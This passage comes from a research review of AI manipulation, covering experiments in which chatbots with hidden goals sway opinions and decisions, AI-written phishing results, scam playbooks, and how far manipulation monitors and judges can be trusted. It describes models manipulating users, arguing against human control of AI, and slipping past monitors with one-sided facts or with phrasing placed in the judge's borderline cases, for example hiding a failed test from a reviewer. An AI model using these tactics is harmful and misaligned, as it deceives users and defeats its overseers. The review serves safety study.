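- othering and maligning: attributing bad qualities to an out-group, or blaming someone unfairly;
- doubt in the environment: undermining confidence in what other people, the news or institutions say;
- doubt in perception: making people question their own memory, abilities or point of view;
- false promises: offering a reward that the speaker cannot guarantee and that is very unlikely to arrive;
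- social conformity pressure: pushing people to follow the norms of a group;
- false urgency or scarcity.

The list names and defines weaknesses, which is the lowest of the four levels of detail. It omits deference to authority and reciprocity, so a monitor that used only this list would have no basis for flagging a false claim that the legal department had already cleared a request.

The researchers ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal of moving their opinion in one direction and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another third chatted with the same model with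 the same secret goal, but the researchers left out the instructions to use the cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest read information cards, which were also one-sided, so the study compares the chatbot with persuasive text, a much tougher comparison than no influence.

The policy questions were real ones, such as whether Britain should build high-speed rail. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two food supplements, one of them stronger but with more drawbacks. (The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements.)

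The researchers measured four outcomes. People who began neutral or on the favoured side counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. People who began on the other side counted as changing sides if they crossed the middle. The other two outcomes were actions. People could commit in principle, for example by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, or commit money by giving up or staking part of a small bonus.

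The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards. A value of 2 means that the odds of the outcome were twice as high as among people who read the cards. The first number in each cell is for the model told to use the cues, and the second is for the model given only the goal. An asterisk marks results that did not differ significantly from those for the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
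|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04\* / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79\* |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20\* / 1.16\* | 1.07\* / 1.05\* |
| Commitment of money | 1.25\* / 1.25\* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16\* / 1.02\* |

The chatbot was most effective in finance. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured fund or were neutral, 49% strengthened their preference after talking to the model with cue instructions and 42% after talking to the model with only a goal, against 17% after reading the cards. Some of this difference may be due to learning, since a chatbot, unlike a card, can answer questions about a fund. In health the chatbot did badly, partly because the cards did well. The health cards were reviews from a focus group, which people may find more convincing than analysts' opinions. Participants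 also found the health chatbot repetitive and less helpful, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on medical subjects made its conversation duller.

### More cues, similar results

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked their judge only on that subject. The model with cue instructions used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses, and the model with only a goal did so in 8.8%. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most common. So a model can produce some manipulation without instructions to manipulate, merely from having something to argue for. (It had instructions not to deceive people, but one can frighten someone or make them feel guilty without lying.)

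One version of the model had more than three times as many cues as the other, but this made surprisingly little difference. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes, or in nine of the twelve comparisons across all three subjects.

The three exceptions were all about beliefs, and in each the model with cue instructions did better than the model with only a goal. In finance it strengthened more beliefs, 49% against 42%. In health it strengthened 59% of the beliefs it could have strengthened, against 50%, and it got 55% of opponents to change sides, against 41%. The health model with only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. It is unclear whether the cues caused these gaps, because nobody counted cues in the finance and health conversations. The two versions also had different instructions about deception, which could have changed how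 they argued in other ways.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the cue instructions had no effect. The odds ratio is higher for the model with cue instructions in eleven of the comparison's twelve rows, and equal in the twelfth. The twelve results aren't independent, because the same people contributed to several outcomes, but the figures fit a small benefit from the cues at least as well as they fit no benefit. The study does make it unlikely that tripling the number of cues comes close to tripling the effect.

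People changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned others. No individual cue was significantly associated with what people did. The model may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting, so these results don't show that guilt backfires. To find out, researchers would have to assign single cues at random. Experiments on persuasion strategies that do something similar are a better guide to which techniques work.

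Results also varied by country. They differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, whereas British and American participants were more alike. A developer who tests only in the United States may therefore learn little about users in India.

### How far to trust the judge

To check their judge, Akbulut and colleagues took 499 model responses from 271 conversations, some from earlier studies and some simulated. They collected 5,401 labels from crowd-workers, as well as labels from experts and their own team. On clear examples, which two to five outside experts had labelled, the judge was right 95% of the time, 93% of its flags were correct, and it found 94% of the cues.

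They then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, leaving out the obviously innocent ones. Two people labelled each response. The updated judge's labels matched theirs only 57% of the time, and 70% of its flags were correct according to their labels. When experts labelled a small sample of these hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement with ordinary people was −0.05.

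Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. That is a generous interpretation of an agreement score of 0.15. The sample was small and contained only borderline cases, which lower any measure of agreement. Even so, experts and ordinary readers seem to disagree about where manipulation begins, as philosophers do, and improving the judge won't resolve that.

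Some of the 8.8% may be false alarms. The simulated conversations, where a second language model played the participant, help check how much. When the model under test had no side to argue and only had to help the participant decide, the judge found cues in 1.9% of its responses. Even if all of those were mistakes, false alarms at that rate would explain less than a quarter of the 8.8%. The check isn't conclusive, though, because the judge may mistake honest advocacy for manipulation more often than it does neutral help.

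A rate of 1.9% is low enough for an evaluation, which only needs averages, but is more of a problem for a monitor. If each honest response had a 1.9% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 17% of honest ten-response conversations would contain at least one. A reviewer would soon tire of these, so a practical monitor would have to require several cues or a very clear one before raising an alarm, and would miss some real attempts as a result.

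Evaluations that use simulated participants may also produce misleadingly high cue rates. In the simulated conversations, the rates were 64.5% when the model was instructed to use the cues and 22.3% when it was given only a goal, both more than double the rates with real people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how simulated participants behave. They could also push the model harder when no person was on the other end.

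### Attempts, success and influence without a cue

In the policy conversations, the model given only a goal used none of the eight cues in 91% of its responses, yet it changed more minds than the cards did. A monitor that counted these cues would have passed most of its responses.

Some of this influence was presumably fair argument, which a monitor should let through. But the model had a hidden goal and argued for one side, and no cue on the list covers an accurate but lopsided choice of facts. (Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an AI system persuaded people mainly by supplying facts.) For oversight, this may well be the more serious gap. An AI agent that needs approval for a software change could describe the nine tests that passed and leave out the one that failed. That message would contain no guilt, fear or false urgency, so a manipulation monitor would be of little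 help to the reviewer, who needs the full test log.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) examines whether manipulation detectors track changes in belief. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness, investing and whether to trust companies with personal data. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful (such as selling something) or benign, and in some it tailored its answers to a profile of the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

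The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from earlier detection tools. Eight of the nine scores had no significant correlation with the size of the belief change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14. These detectors may be good at finding manipulative language, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, but their scores are weak predictors of belief change.

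Language models did better when the researchers directly asked them to predict each person's final rating. Correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 across four models. However, the best model was typically off by 20 points, only slightly better than the error of about 22 points from predicting the same average change for everyone. A monitor of this kind might identify risky groups of conversations, but it couldn't reliably identify individual reviewers who had been misled.

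Shen and colleagues also offer a taxonomy, PUPPET, in which manipulation depends on more than wording. They judge whether an influence is manipulative by how far it is hidden, exploits a weakness or targets an individual. They judge separately whether it is wrong, based on who benefits, how vulnerable the person is and whether she can undo the result. Hidden purpose is the hardest of these to detect for a monitor that reads only messages. A monitor that can also read the operator's instructions to the system could compare them with what the system says it is doing. This would catch a shopping assistant secretly instructed to sell the expensive model, but not a system that had acquired a bad aim in training, since nobody would have written that aim down.

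Counting attempts is still useful. A model that keeps trying to make its reviewers feel guilty has a problem, even if the reviewers are unmoved. Developers can also count attempts before release, but they can learn whether those attempts succeed only by exposing people to the model. However, a low cue count shows only that the model rarely uses those cues, which doesn't mean people are safe from its influence.

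### Tests that count other things

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea of dark patterns from website design to chatbots. It uses 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's own products, fostering a false friendship to keep the user coming back, flattering the user's existing views, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when the user asked only for a summary or a rewording. Harmful content is an odd inclusion, since a model that helps a user write misinformation is not manipulating that user.

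Across 14 models, three AI judges found a dark pattern in 48% of responses on average. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and flattery the least common, at 13%. These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier and come from prompts written to elicit bad behaviour, so they don't show how often ordinary users encounter dark patterns today. The judges may also have favoured some models. The Gemini judge rated Gemini models' answers as less biased towards Google's products than the other two judges did. Kran and colleagues used three judges to reduce this problem, which seems sensible for anyone building a monitor.

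The Attempt-to-Persuade Evaluation, from the research organisation FAR.AI, does not use a list of techniques. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions, whether or not it succeeds. The researchers instruct a model to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and a second model judges whether it tried. The 600 statements fall into six categories, from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to clearly harmful acts such as joining a terrorist group. Simulating the user avoids the ethical problem of trying such persuasion on people. The evaluation also catches influence that uses no listed technique. However, it counts a sound argument as an attempt just as it counts a threat, so it measures what a model will argue for and not whether it argues manipulatively.

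Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test that February on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone of the clearly harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so only 35% of the time. One of the six categories concerns undermining human control of AI, and here even the two better models refused only 15–20% of the time or so. That is an improvement on roughly zero, but it means they would usually make the case when someone asked them to. (The test involves an open instruction. A model that worked covertly on its own overseers would be a different and more worrying thing, as the 2025 paper notes.)

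The Gemini result also depended heavily on the settings. Removing two sentences from the instructions lowered the rate of attempts on harmful topics to 75%. Setting the model to reason at greater length before answering lowered the rate from about 90% to about 25%. The other two models stayed near zero at either reasoning setting. A single headline percentage can therefore hide how much the result depends on the tester's choice of settings.

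### What happens once a test is public

Other researchers can repeat a public test and find its mistakes, and developers can train on it. Kran and colleagues suggest that companies fine-tune their models against DarkBench to remove the dark patterns. If the training works as intended, the model stops misleading people in general use. But it may only learn to behave well on prompts that resemble the 660 prompts in DarkBench. The score improves in both cases, so nobody can tell which has happened without testing the model on prompts the developer has never seen.

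Training against a judge has a similar weakness. Suppose a developer rewards a model for making sales and for producing text in which the judge finds no manipulative cues. The model could become more honest. It could also learn phrasing that puts the same pressure on customers but that the judge misses because it falls among the borderline cases, where Google DeepMind's judge agreed with people little more than half the time. This can happen without the developer intending it, because training favours whatever earns the reward.

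Someone with bad intentions could also reverse the reward and train a model to use as many cues as possible. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark could be misused. The labelled examples and the working judge would help such a person more than the list of cue names, because training needs examples and a score.

A test can spoil by accident as well. If its prompts find their way into pretraining data, a later model may recognise them and answer as it would in an exam. (Removing manipulation text from the training data of the monitor itself would be a different matter, since a monitor may need that text to know what manipulation looks like.)

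Tests with human participants are harder to game in these ways, because the score depends on what people believe and do afterwards. King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to run its human studies. Another laboratory can use them to repeat the experiment with new participants, and a developer who trained a model on the information cards would gain very little. But such tests are slow and expensive. Few developers will recruit ten thousand people for every new version of a model, so AI judges will do most of the routine testing.

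### Which rules call for these tests

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, both the code and the Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Article 5 of the Act bans certain manipulative practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

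Tests that count manipulative cues don't establish harm, and researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes as a stand-in, such as a bonus of a few dollars. Regulators will have to decide how far results about a lost bonus apply to larger losses, such as a pension.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company watches for and how it will respond to them. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. King described the level as exploratory in March 2026. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 on Google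 DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, keeps harmful manipulation among its misuse levels, according to the contents of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

The company used an earlier round of the same human studies to test Gemini 3 Pro against this level. It reported that the model tried to manipulate people more than its predecessor had, but found no evidence that it succeeded more. Kowal and colleagues objected that the study was too small to be very reassuring. The odds that a participant would change sides were on average more than twice as high as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide for the difference to be significant. They think the newer model was most likely more persuasive.

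Their objection is strong. In ordinary science, a researcher who fails to find an effect cannot claim one, but a company that fails to find a dangerous ability releases the model. A smaller study is more likely to miss the ability, so it makes release easier. A company could guard against this by stating in advance how large an increase its study must be able to detect.

King adds that these studies measure general manipulative ability, and that Google separately tests safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety. The FAR.AI results therefore don't contradict Google's, because a model can be ordinary at changing minds about index funds and still argue for violence far too readily.

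OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the categories of dangerous ability tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Google DeepMind's framework. The company said it would address persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures can stop a customer who runs an influence campaign, but this approach relies less on testing how persuasive a new model is before release.

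## How much a catalogue adds to a manipulator's success

A swindler could read a public catalogue from beginning to end, go on to rob a thousand people, and owe none of his success to it. The case against publication rests largely on marginal uplift, which can be written as a subtraction:

*uplift = success with the catalogue and everything else he has − success with everything else alone*

Swindlers have a good deal more to draw on besides a catalogue than they did when Cialdini's first edition came out. They have their own experience, older books, other people's scams to copy, and now chatbots that write fluently in many languages and were probably trained on text describing the same weaknesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner succeeds with 4% of his targets on his own, 10% with a chatbot's help, and 11% with both the chatbot and a catalogue. The catalogue's uplift is then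 one percentage point, because the chatbot alone accounts for the other six points of the increase. One point could still do a lot of harm, since across a million targets it means 10,000 more victims.

Most experiments on AI persuasion compare a persuasive system with no persuasion, which measures how persuasive the system is but not how much a catalogue of vulnerabilities adds. Measuring this uplift requires the same manipulator to target two similar groups, with access to the catalogue for only one of them. None of the experiments below used the catalogues described earlier, but several gave a person or a model a comparable set of techniques.

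### Phishing with and without rules

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, recruited 112 people around Harvard University by telling them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person received one of four emails offering a Starbucks gift card. The first, the control, was a real phishing message from an online collection. GPT-4 wrote the second from a short request. A person wrote the third by following the V-Triad, a set of rules drawn from real phishing emails for exploiting the habits and biases people use to decide what to trust. The researchers produced the fourth with GPT-4, using the V-Triad to guide their requests.

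| Email | Clicked, out of everyone | Clicked, leaving out people who never responded |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

The columns differ because only 77 of the 112 people answered a follow-up message. The second column leaves out those who neither clicked nor answered, on the assumption that they rarely check their email.

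GPT-4 with the rules had a click rate 13 percentage points higher than GPT-4 alone on the first count and 37 points higher on the second. Either increase would be large, but the experiment was too small to measure the effect precisely. With about 28 people in each group, the margin of error on the 13-point difference is roughly 25 points either way. The figures also imply that nearly half of the people who got the combined email never responded, compared with about one in eight of those who got the V-Triad email. This difference in response rates makes the 81% figure hard to trust.

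The emails also differed in ways that have little to do with psychology. Those written with the V-Triad had a logo and mentioned the recipient's university. The GPT-4 email didn't name the university, although the researchers say that correcting their prompt slightly fixed this. An attacker could make the same correction without knowing about the V-Triad. Because each group received only one email design, the effect of any quirk in that design is counted as an effect of the method.

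Applying the rules also took time. Heiding and colleagues estimated that preparing the emails took 5 minutes with GPT-4 alone and 127 minutes with GPT-4 and the V-Triad. At the $100 an hour they assumed for the attacker's time, the rules cost about $203 extra and, going by the lower click rates, brought in about 15 more clicks. That is roughly $14 per extra click, which is cheap for someone emptying bank accounts but far too expensive for someone sending bulk spam.

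In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) automated most of the work of spear phishing with a tool that looked people up online, wrote each of them a personal email and sent it. Among 101 participants, 12% clicked on a generic email, 54% on one written by human experts, 54% on a fully automated one and 56% on an automated one that a person had helped with. In 2023 the researchers had needed to coax a good email out of GPT-4 by hand, but a year later human help made almost no difference.

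The follow-up can't show whether the rules helped, because every group except the control had them. The human experts followed the V-Triad and Cialdini's principles, and the researchers put the same material in the AI system's instructions. The result does show that a model can apply published rules about as successfully as an expert can, at least when it also knows more about each target (the experts sent one email to their whole group).

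Knowing about the target can help by itself. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 American workers, using increasing amounts of information the workers had supplied about themselves. When GPT-4o was given only the worker's employer, workers said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses. This rose to 43.0% when it was also given the worker's name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. GPT-4o chose its own persuasion tactics at every level, so the increase probably reflects the personal details more than better tactics.

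These people knew that the emails were simulated and only said what they would do. Still, they explained that details that didn't fit their work made them suspicious. Of the comments that were positive or negative about the personal details, about a third were negative. A general catalogue doesn't contain anyone's job title or a coworker's name, so the phisher still has to find these and get them right.

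### Changing people's minds

A much larger experiment came close to making the comparison needed to measure uplift. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight instructions to each conversation. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each described one approach, such as telling stories, supplying facts and evidence, presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values (moral reframing), or drawing out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The last instruction described all six approaches and let the model use any or none of them.

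The basic instruction shifted opinion by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The information instruction shifted it by 10.60 points, or 27% more. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.37 points (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.81), so the combined list can't have added more than that, or about 16%. Moral reframing and deep canvassing both did significantly worse than the basic instruction, so a propagandist who picked either from a textbook would have been less persuasive than one who gave the model no strategy.

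So the most useful advice was to give people a lot of facts, which doesn't rely on a little-known weakness of the human mind. This isn't always honest persuasion, though. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under the other instructions. But the false claims didn't seem to be what made it persuasive, since telling another model to make things up did not make that model more persuasive.

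Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations. This gained 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. In the second, they trained a separate AI system, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the most promising. This gained 2.32 points with open models, which anyone can download and modify. It raised a small one from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points on average.

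This suggests that a misuser has more to gain from data on what works than from examples of successful persuasion. The researchers needed tens of thousands of conversations, with the change in opinion after each one, to train the reward model. A list of named weaknesses contains no such data, and even an entry with an effect size gives only an average. If a research group released its full conversations and outcomes alongside a catalogue, those data would be more useful to a misuser than the catalogue.

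### Teaching the method to expert persuaders

Those experiments gave techniques to a model, but a human manipulator may also want to learn from a catalogue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. The study compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were offered cash prizes and paid to prepare. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

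Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could read the AI's instructions, practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. This is more than any public catalogue offers, yet their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

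The debaters did learn part of the method, making 54% more checkable claims per conversation than before. But they couldn't type fast enough to match the AI, which wrote almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it averaged 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the volume of information, not from any trick that a reader could learn.

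Elite debaters had little left to learn, so a beginner might gain more from the same coaching. But ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions by 4.7 points, and the debaters shifted them by 8.3 before coaching, so years of training and competition added at most 3.6 points. Handing the conversation to an AI system added 8.2. Someone with a capable chatbot therefore has little reason to study a catalogue to become more persuasive themselves.

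### Getting people to act

Scammers want a payment or a password more than agreement, and the techniques that change opinions may not be the ones that make people act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The second of their two experiments, with 9,950 participants, compared eight strategies from published research. One strategy again described the other seven to the model and let it choose among them.

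The combined strategy did best this time, raising the share of people who signed by 23.7 percentage points over a control conversation. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments by 20.6. Giving facts about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points. Across the strategies, the effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing.

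The 7.5-point advantage over facts is the best evidence that a list of psychological techniques can help a persuader, but it probably overstates how much the list adds. The experiment did not test the model without a prescribed strategy, and the model might have used commitments and planning anyway. The advantage over the best single technique was only 2.5 points, which could be chance with about 1,000 people per strategy.

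Signing a petition is also fairly harmless, and the effects occurred mostly among people who already supported the cause. That limits the comparison with fraud, where victims would usually refuse if they understood what was happening. But many scams start with something the victim already wants, such as companionship or a good investment.

Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the harder problem for a persuader is getting people into a conversation at all. Unlike a scammer's targets, their participants were paid to talk to the AI. If most of a scammer's messages go unanswered, a catalogue that improves the conversation does nothing for most attempts.

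A chatbot may need very little instruction to outperform professionals at getting people to act. In the last experiment of the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI system to use one strategy, explaining what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, but a fraud victim could already have lost money by then.

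### Steering people towards harmful choices

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied a situation closer to fraud, in which an assistant works against the person it is advising. Their 233 participants considered either three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o and rated them again.

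For some participants, GPT-4o was a neutral adviser. For others, it had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options. It was also given a description of the participant's personality and told to consider what that person might be vulnerable to. For a third group, it had the same goal and information, plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychological research. The difference in success between the two manipulative agents directly measures what the list added.

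| Share of decisions that moved to a harmful option | Neutral adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

Giving the agent the list did not increase the number of harmful decisions. (The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the agent without the list, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) Similarly, in Google DeepMind's comparison, a large increase in manipulative cues changed people's decisions surprisingly little.

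The agent with the list may also have been easier to catch. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of its users mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted, compared with 13.2% of users of the agent without the list. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the difference is only between about 11 people and 5. Still, a model working through a list of manipulation techniques could plausibly sound more like a salesman than a model given only a product to sell.

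The results for ratings were slightly different. For purchases, the agent with the list shifted people's ratings of the harmful option further than the other agent did (0.68 standard deviations against 0.48, both relative to the neutral adviser). For emotional problems, it shifted them less (0.34 against 0.56). The experiment was also small. By a rough calculation, its results are consistent with the list raising harmful purchase decisions by 10 points or lowering them by even more.

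Sabour and colleagues published the instructions for all their agents. They acknowledged that this might help people build manipulative systems, but argued that openness matters for science and that elaborate strategies had added little. Their results support this argument for the list of strategies, but less clearly for the rest of the instructions. Even the agent without the list more than doubled the share of harmful purchase decisions, and its instructions are closer to a usable procedure than to a named weakness. A misuser could perhaps write something equally effective in a few minutes, but the study didn't test simpler instructions.

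The agent with the list also chose techniques to suit a particular person, which is much of what Matthew Canham planned to demonstrate with the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy. It relied more on diversion and urgency for purchases and more on pleasant feelings for emotional problems. It still did no more damage than the agent that had to think of its own approach.

### What scam operations already have

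Professional fraudsters also have their own instructions. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks building an emotional relationship by text message and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level scammers trafficked into the work.

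The insiders described detailed playbooks, scripts to copy and paste, and extensive training in how to manipulate people. Managers revised the scripts and adapted them to particular social vulnerabilities, and workers collected facts about each target so their team could decide whom to pursue. This material belongs to two of the four levels of detail, usable procedures and procedures fitted to a particular group. Most entries in public catalogues are far less detailed. A syndicate that tests its scripts on thousands of victims would learn little from an entry saying that lonely people want companionship.

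These operations already use language models too, and Gressel and colleagues found signs that the models could replace much of the workforce. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI agent. The volunteers trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operator. The sample is tiny, but the result fits larger studies in which AI systems were more persuasive than people. A better model could help such a syndicate far more than a better catalogue would.

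Many catalogues, including Cialdini's and Stajano and Wilson's, took their contents from manipulators. According to *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024), early research on persuasion in phishing focused on analysing attackers' own messages. Established fraudsters can learn little about their own trade from a catalogue built this way, but it might still help a newcomer or help a technique spread from one kind of fraud to another.

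If a catalogue instead lists weaknesses that researchers discovered in laboratory experiments on people, there is no particular reason to think that fraudsters already know them.

### Why the results differ

The table shows what each list or course of coaching added, in percentage points (for opinions, points on a 100-point scale).

| Outcome | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a phishing email (2023) | 13 to 37 | GPT-4 with a short request |
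| Political opinions (2025) | at most 1.4 | The same models, told to be as persuasive as possible |
| Political opinions (2026) | 1.0 (not significant) | The same debaters before coaching |
| Petition signatures (2026) | 7.5 | Models told to give facts about the issue |
| Harmful purchases (2025) | −1.8 (not significant) | An agent with the same hidden goal |
| Harmful responses to emotional problems (2025) | −0.8 (not significant) | An agent with the same hidden goal |

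Much of the variation probably comes from how good the manipulator was without the list. In the phishing study, GPT-4 had only a short request and left out an obvious detail. Even without the list, Sabour's agent had a goal, a personality profile and instructions to look for weaknesses, so a list had less to add. If this is right, listing familiar techniques should add less as ordinary chatbots improve. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, by repeating the 2023 phishing comparison with a current model.

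How much a catalogue helps also depends on what the manipulator wants. Facts worked best for changing opinions, while planning and commitment techniques worked better for getting signatures. Someone who wants a quick payment may therefore gain more from a catalogue of psychological techniques than someone who wants to change how people think about immigration.

The level of detail might also explain part of the difference. The V-Triad, which produced the largest gain, gives many concrete examples of how to apply each rule, so it is close to a usable procedure. The lists in the other experiments on AI systems mostly described general approaches. But one small phishing study is weak evidence, and the debaters' coaching was even more detailed yet barely helped them.

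On this evidence, a list of well-known weaknesses probably adds a point or two, or nothing, to the success of someone who already uses a good chatbot to change opinions. A gain of several points is quite possible when the aim is to make people act, or when the entries amount to instructions. The studies of harmful choices and phishing, which are the most relevant to fraud, are the smallest.

### Weaknesses that are not yet public

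All of these lists came from published work. Most of the techniques were probably in the models' pretraining data, so the lists may have added little new information. The small gains show that repeating public knowledge adds little, but they are almost no evidence about the effect of publishing a weakness that no model or fraudster has seen described.

The reward model gives some reason to think that such knowledge could be valuable. It made open models more persuasive simply by choosing among replies they had written, so those models could already write more persuasive replies than they usually gave. This increased their persuasiveness more than training them to copy successful conversations did. Much of what the reward model had learned from people's reactions may just have been a preference for replies with more facts, since the number of claims also rose. The result doesn't show that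 large undiscovered weaknesses exist, and after decades of psychological research there may not be many left.

But researchers studying human oversight will probably look for new weaknesses in areas where psychologists have done little work. They might find, for example, that tired reviewers approve faulty software much more often when test results are ordered a certain way. If they published that finding, other laboratories would know what to fix, but anyone trying to get malicious software past a reviewer could also use it. Existing experiments give no basis for estimating how much it would help an attacker.

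Sabour and colleagues also excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. This was the right way to protect participants, but it means the study can't show how much the list would have helped a manipulator against people in distress, who would be most at risk from a procedure fitted to them.

None of these studies has given beginners a chatbot, handed half of them a catalogue, and counted how many people each group could manipulate. If beginners with only a chatbot succeeded 30% of the time, detecting a rise to 35% with the catalogue would take roughly 1,400 targets in each group, about 50 times as many as in the phishing studies. The experiment would also need harmless stakes and consenting targets, and it still wouldn't show whether publishing a catalogue leads more people to attempt manipulation.

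Testing an unpublished weakness raises a further difficulty, because a successful experiment would confirm and measure a weakness that had only been suspected. Before running the experiment, the researchers would need to decide who could see the result.

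## Catalogues as AI training data

A catalogue can also change a language model without anyone deliberately giving it to the model. For example, a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, might download the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's page on deference to authority for an AI developer. The developer filters the downloaded pages, mainly to remove duplicates and junk, though some developers also try to remove dangerous subjects. If the page gets through, it becomes pretraining data. The model is trained to predict each word of the page from the words before it, as it is with hundreds of millions of other pages, and learns patterns that many of them share. The developer then trains the model to behave like a helpful assistant, often by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. This stage is called post-training, and the page can affect users only if what the model learned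 from it remains afterwards.

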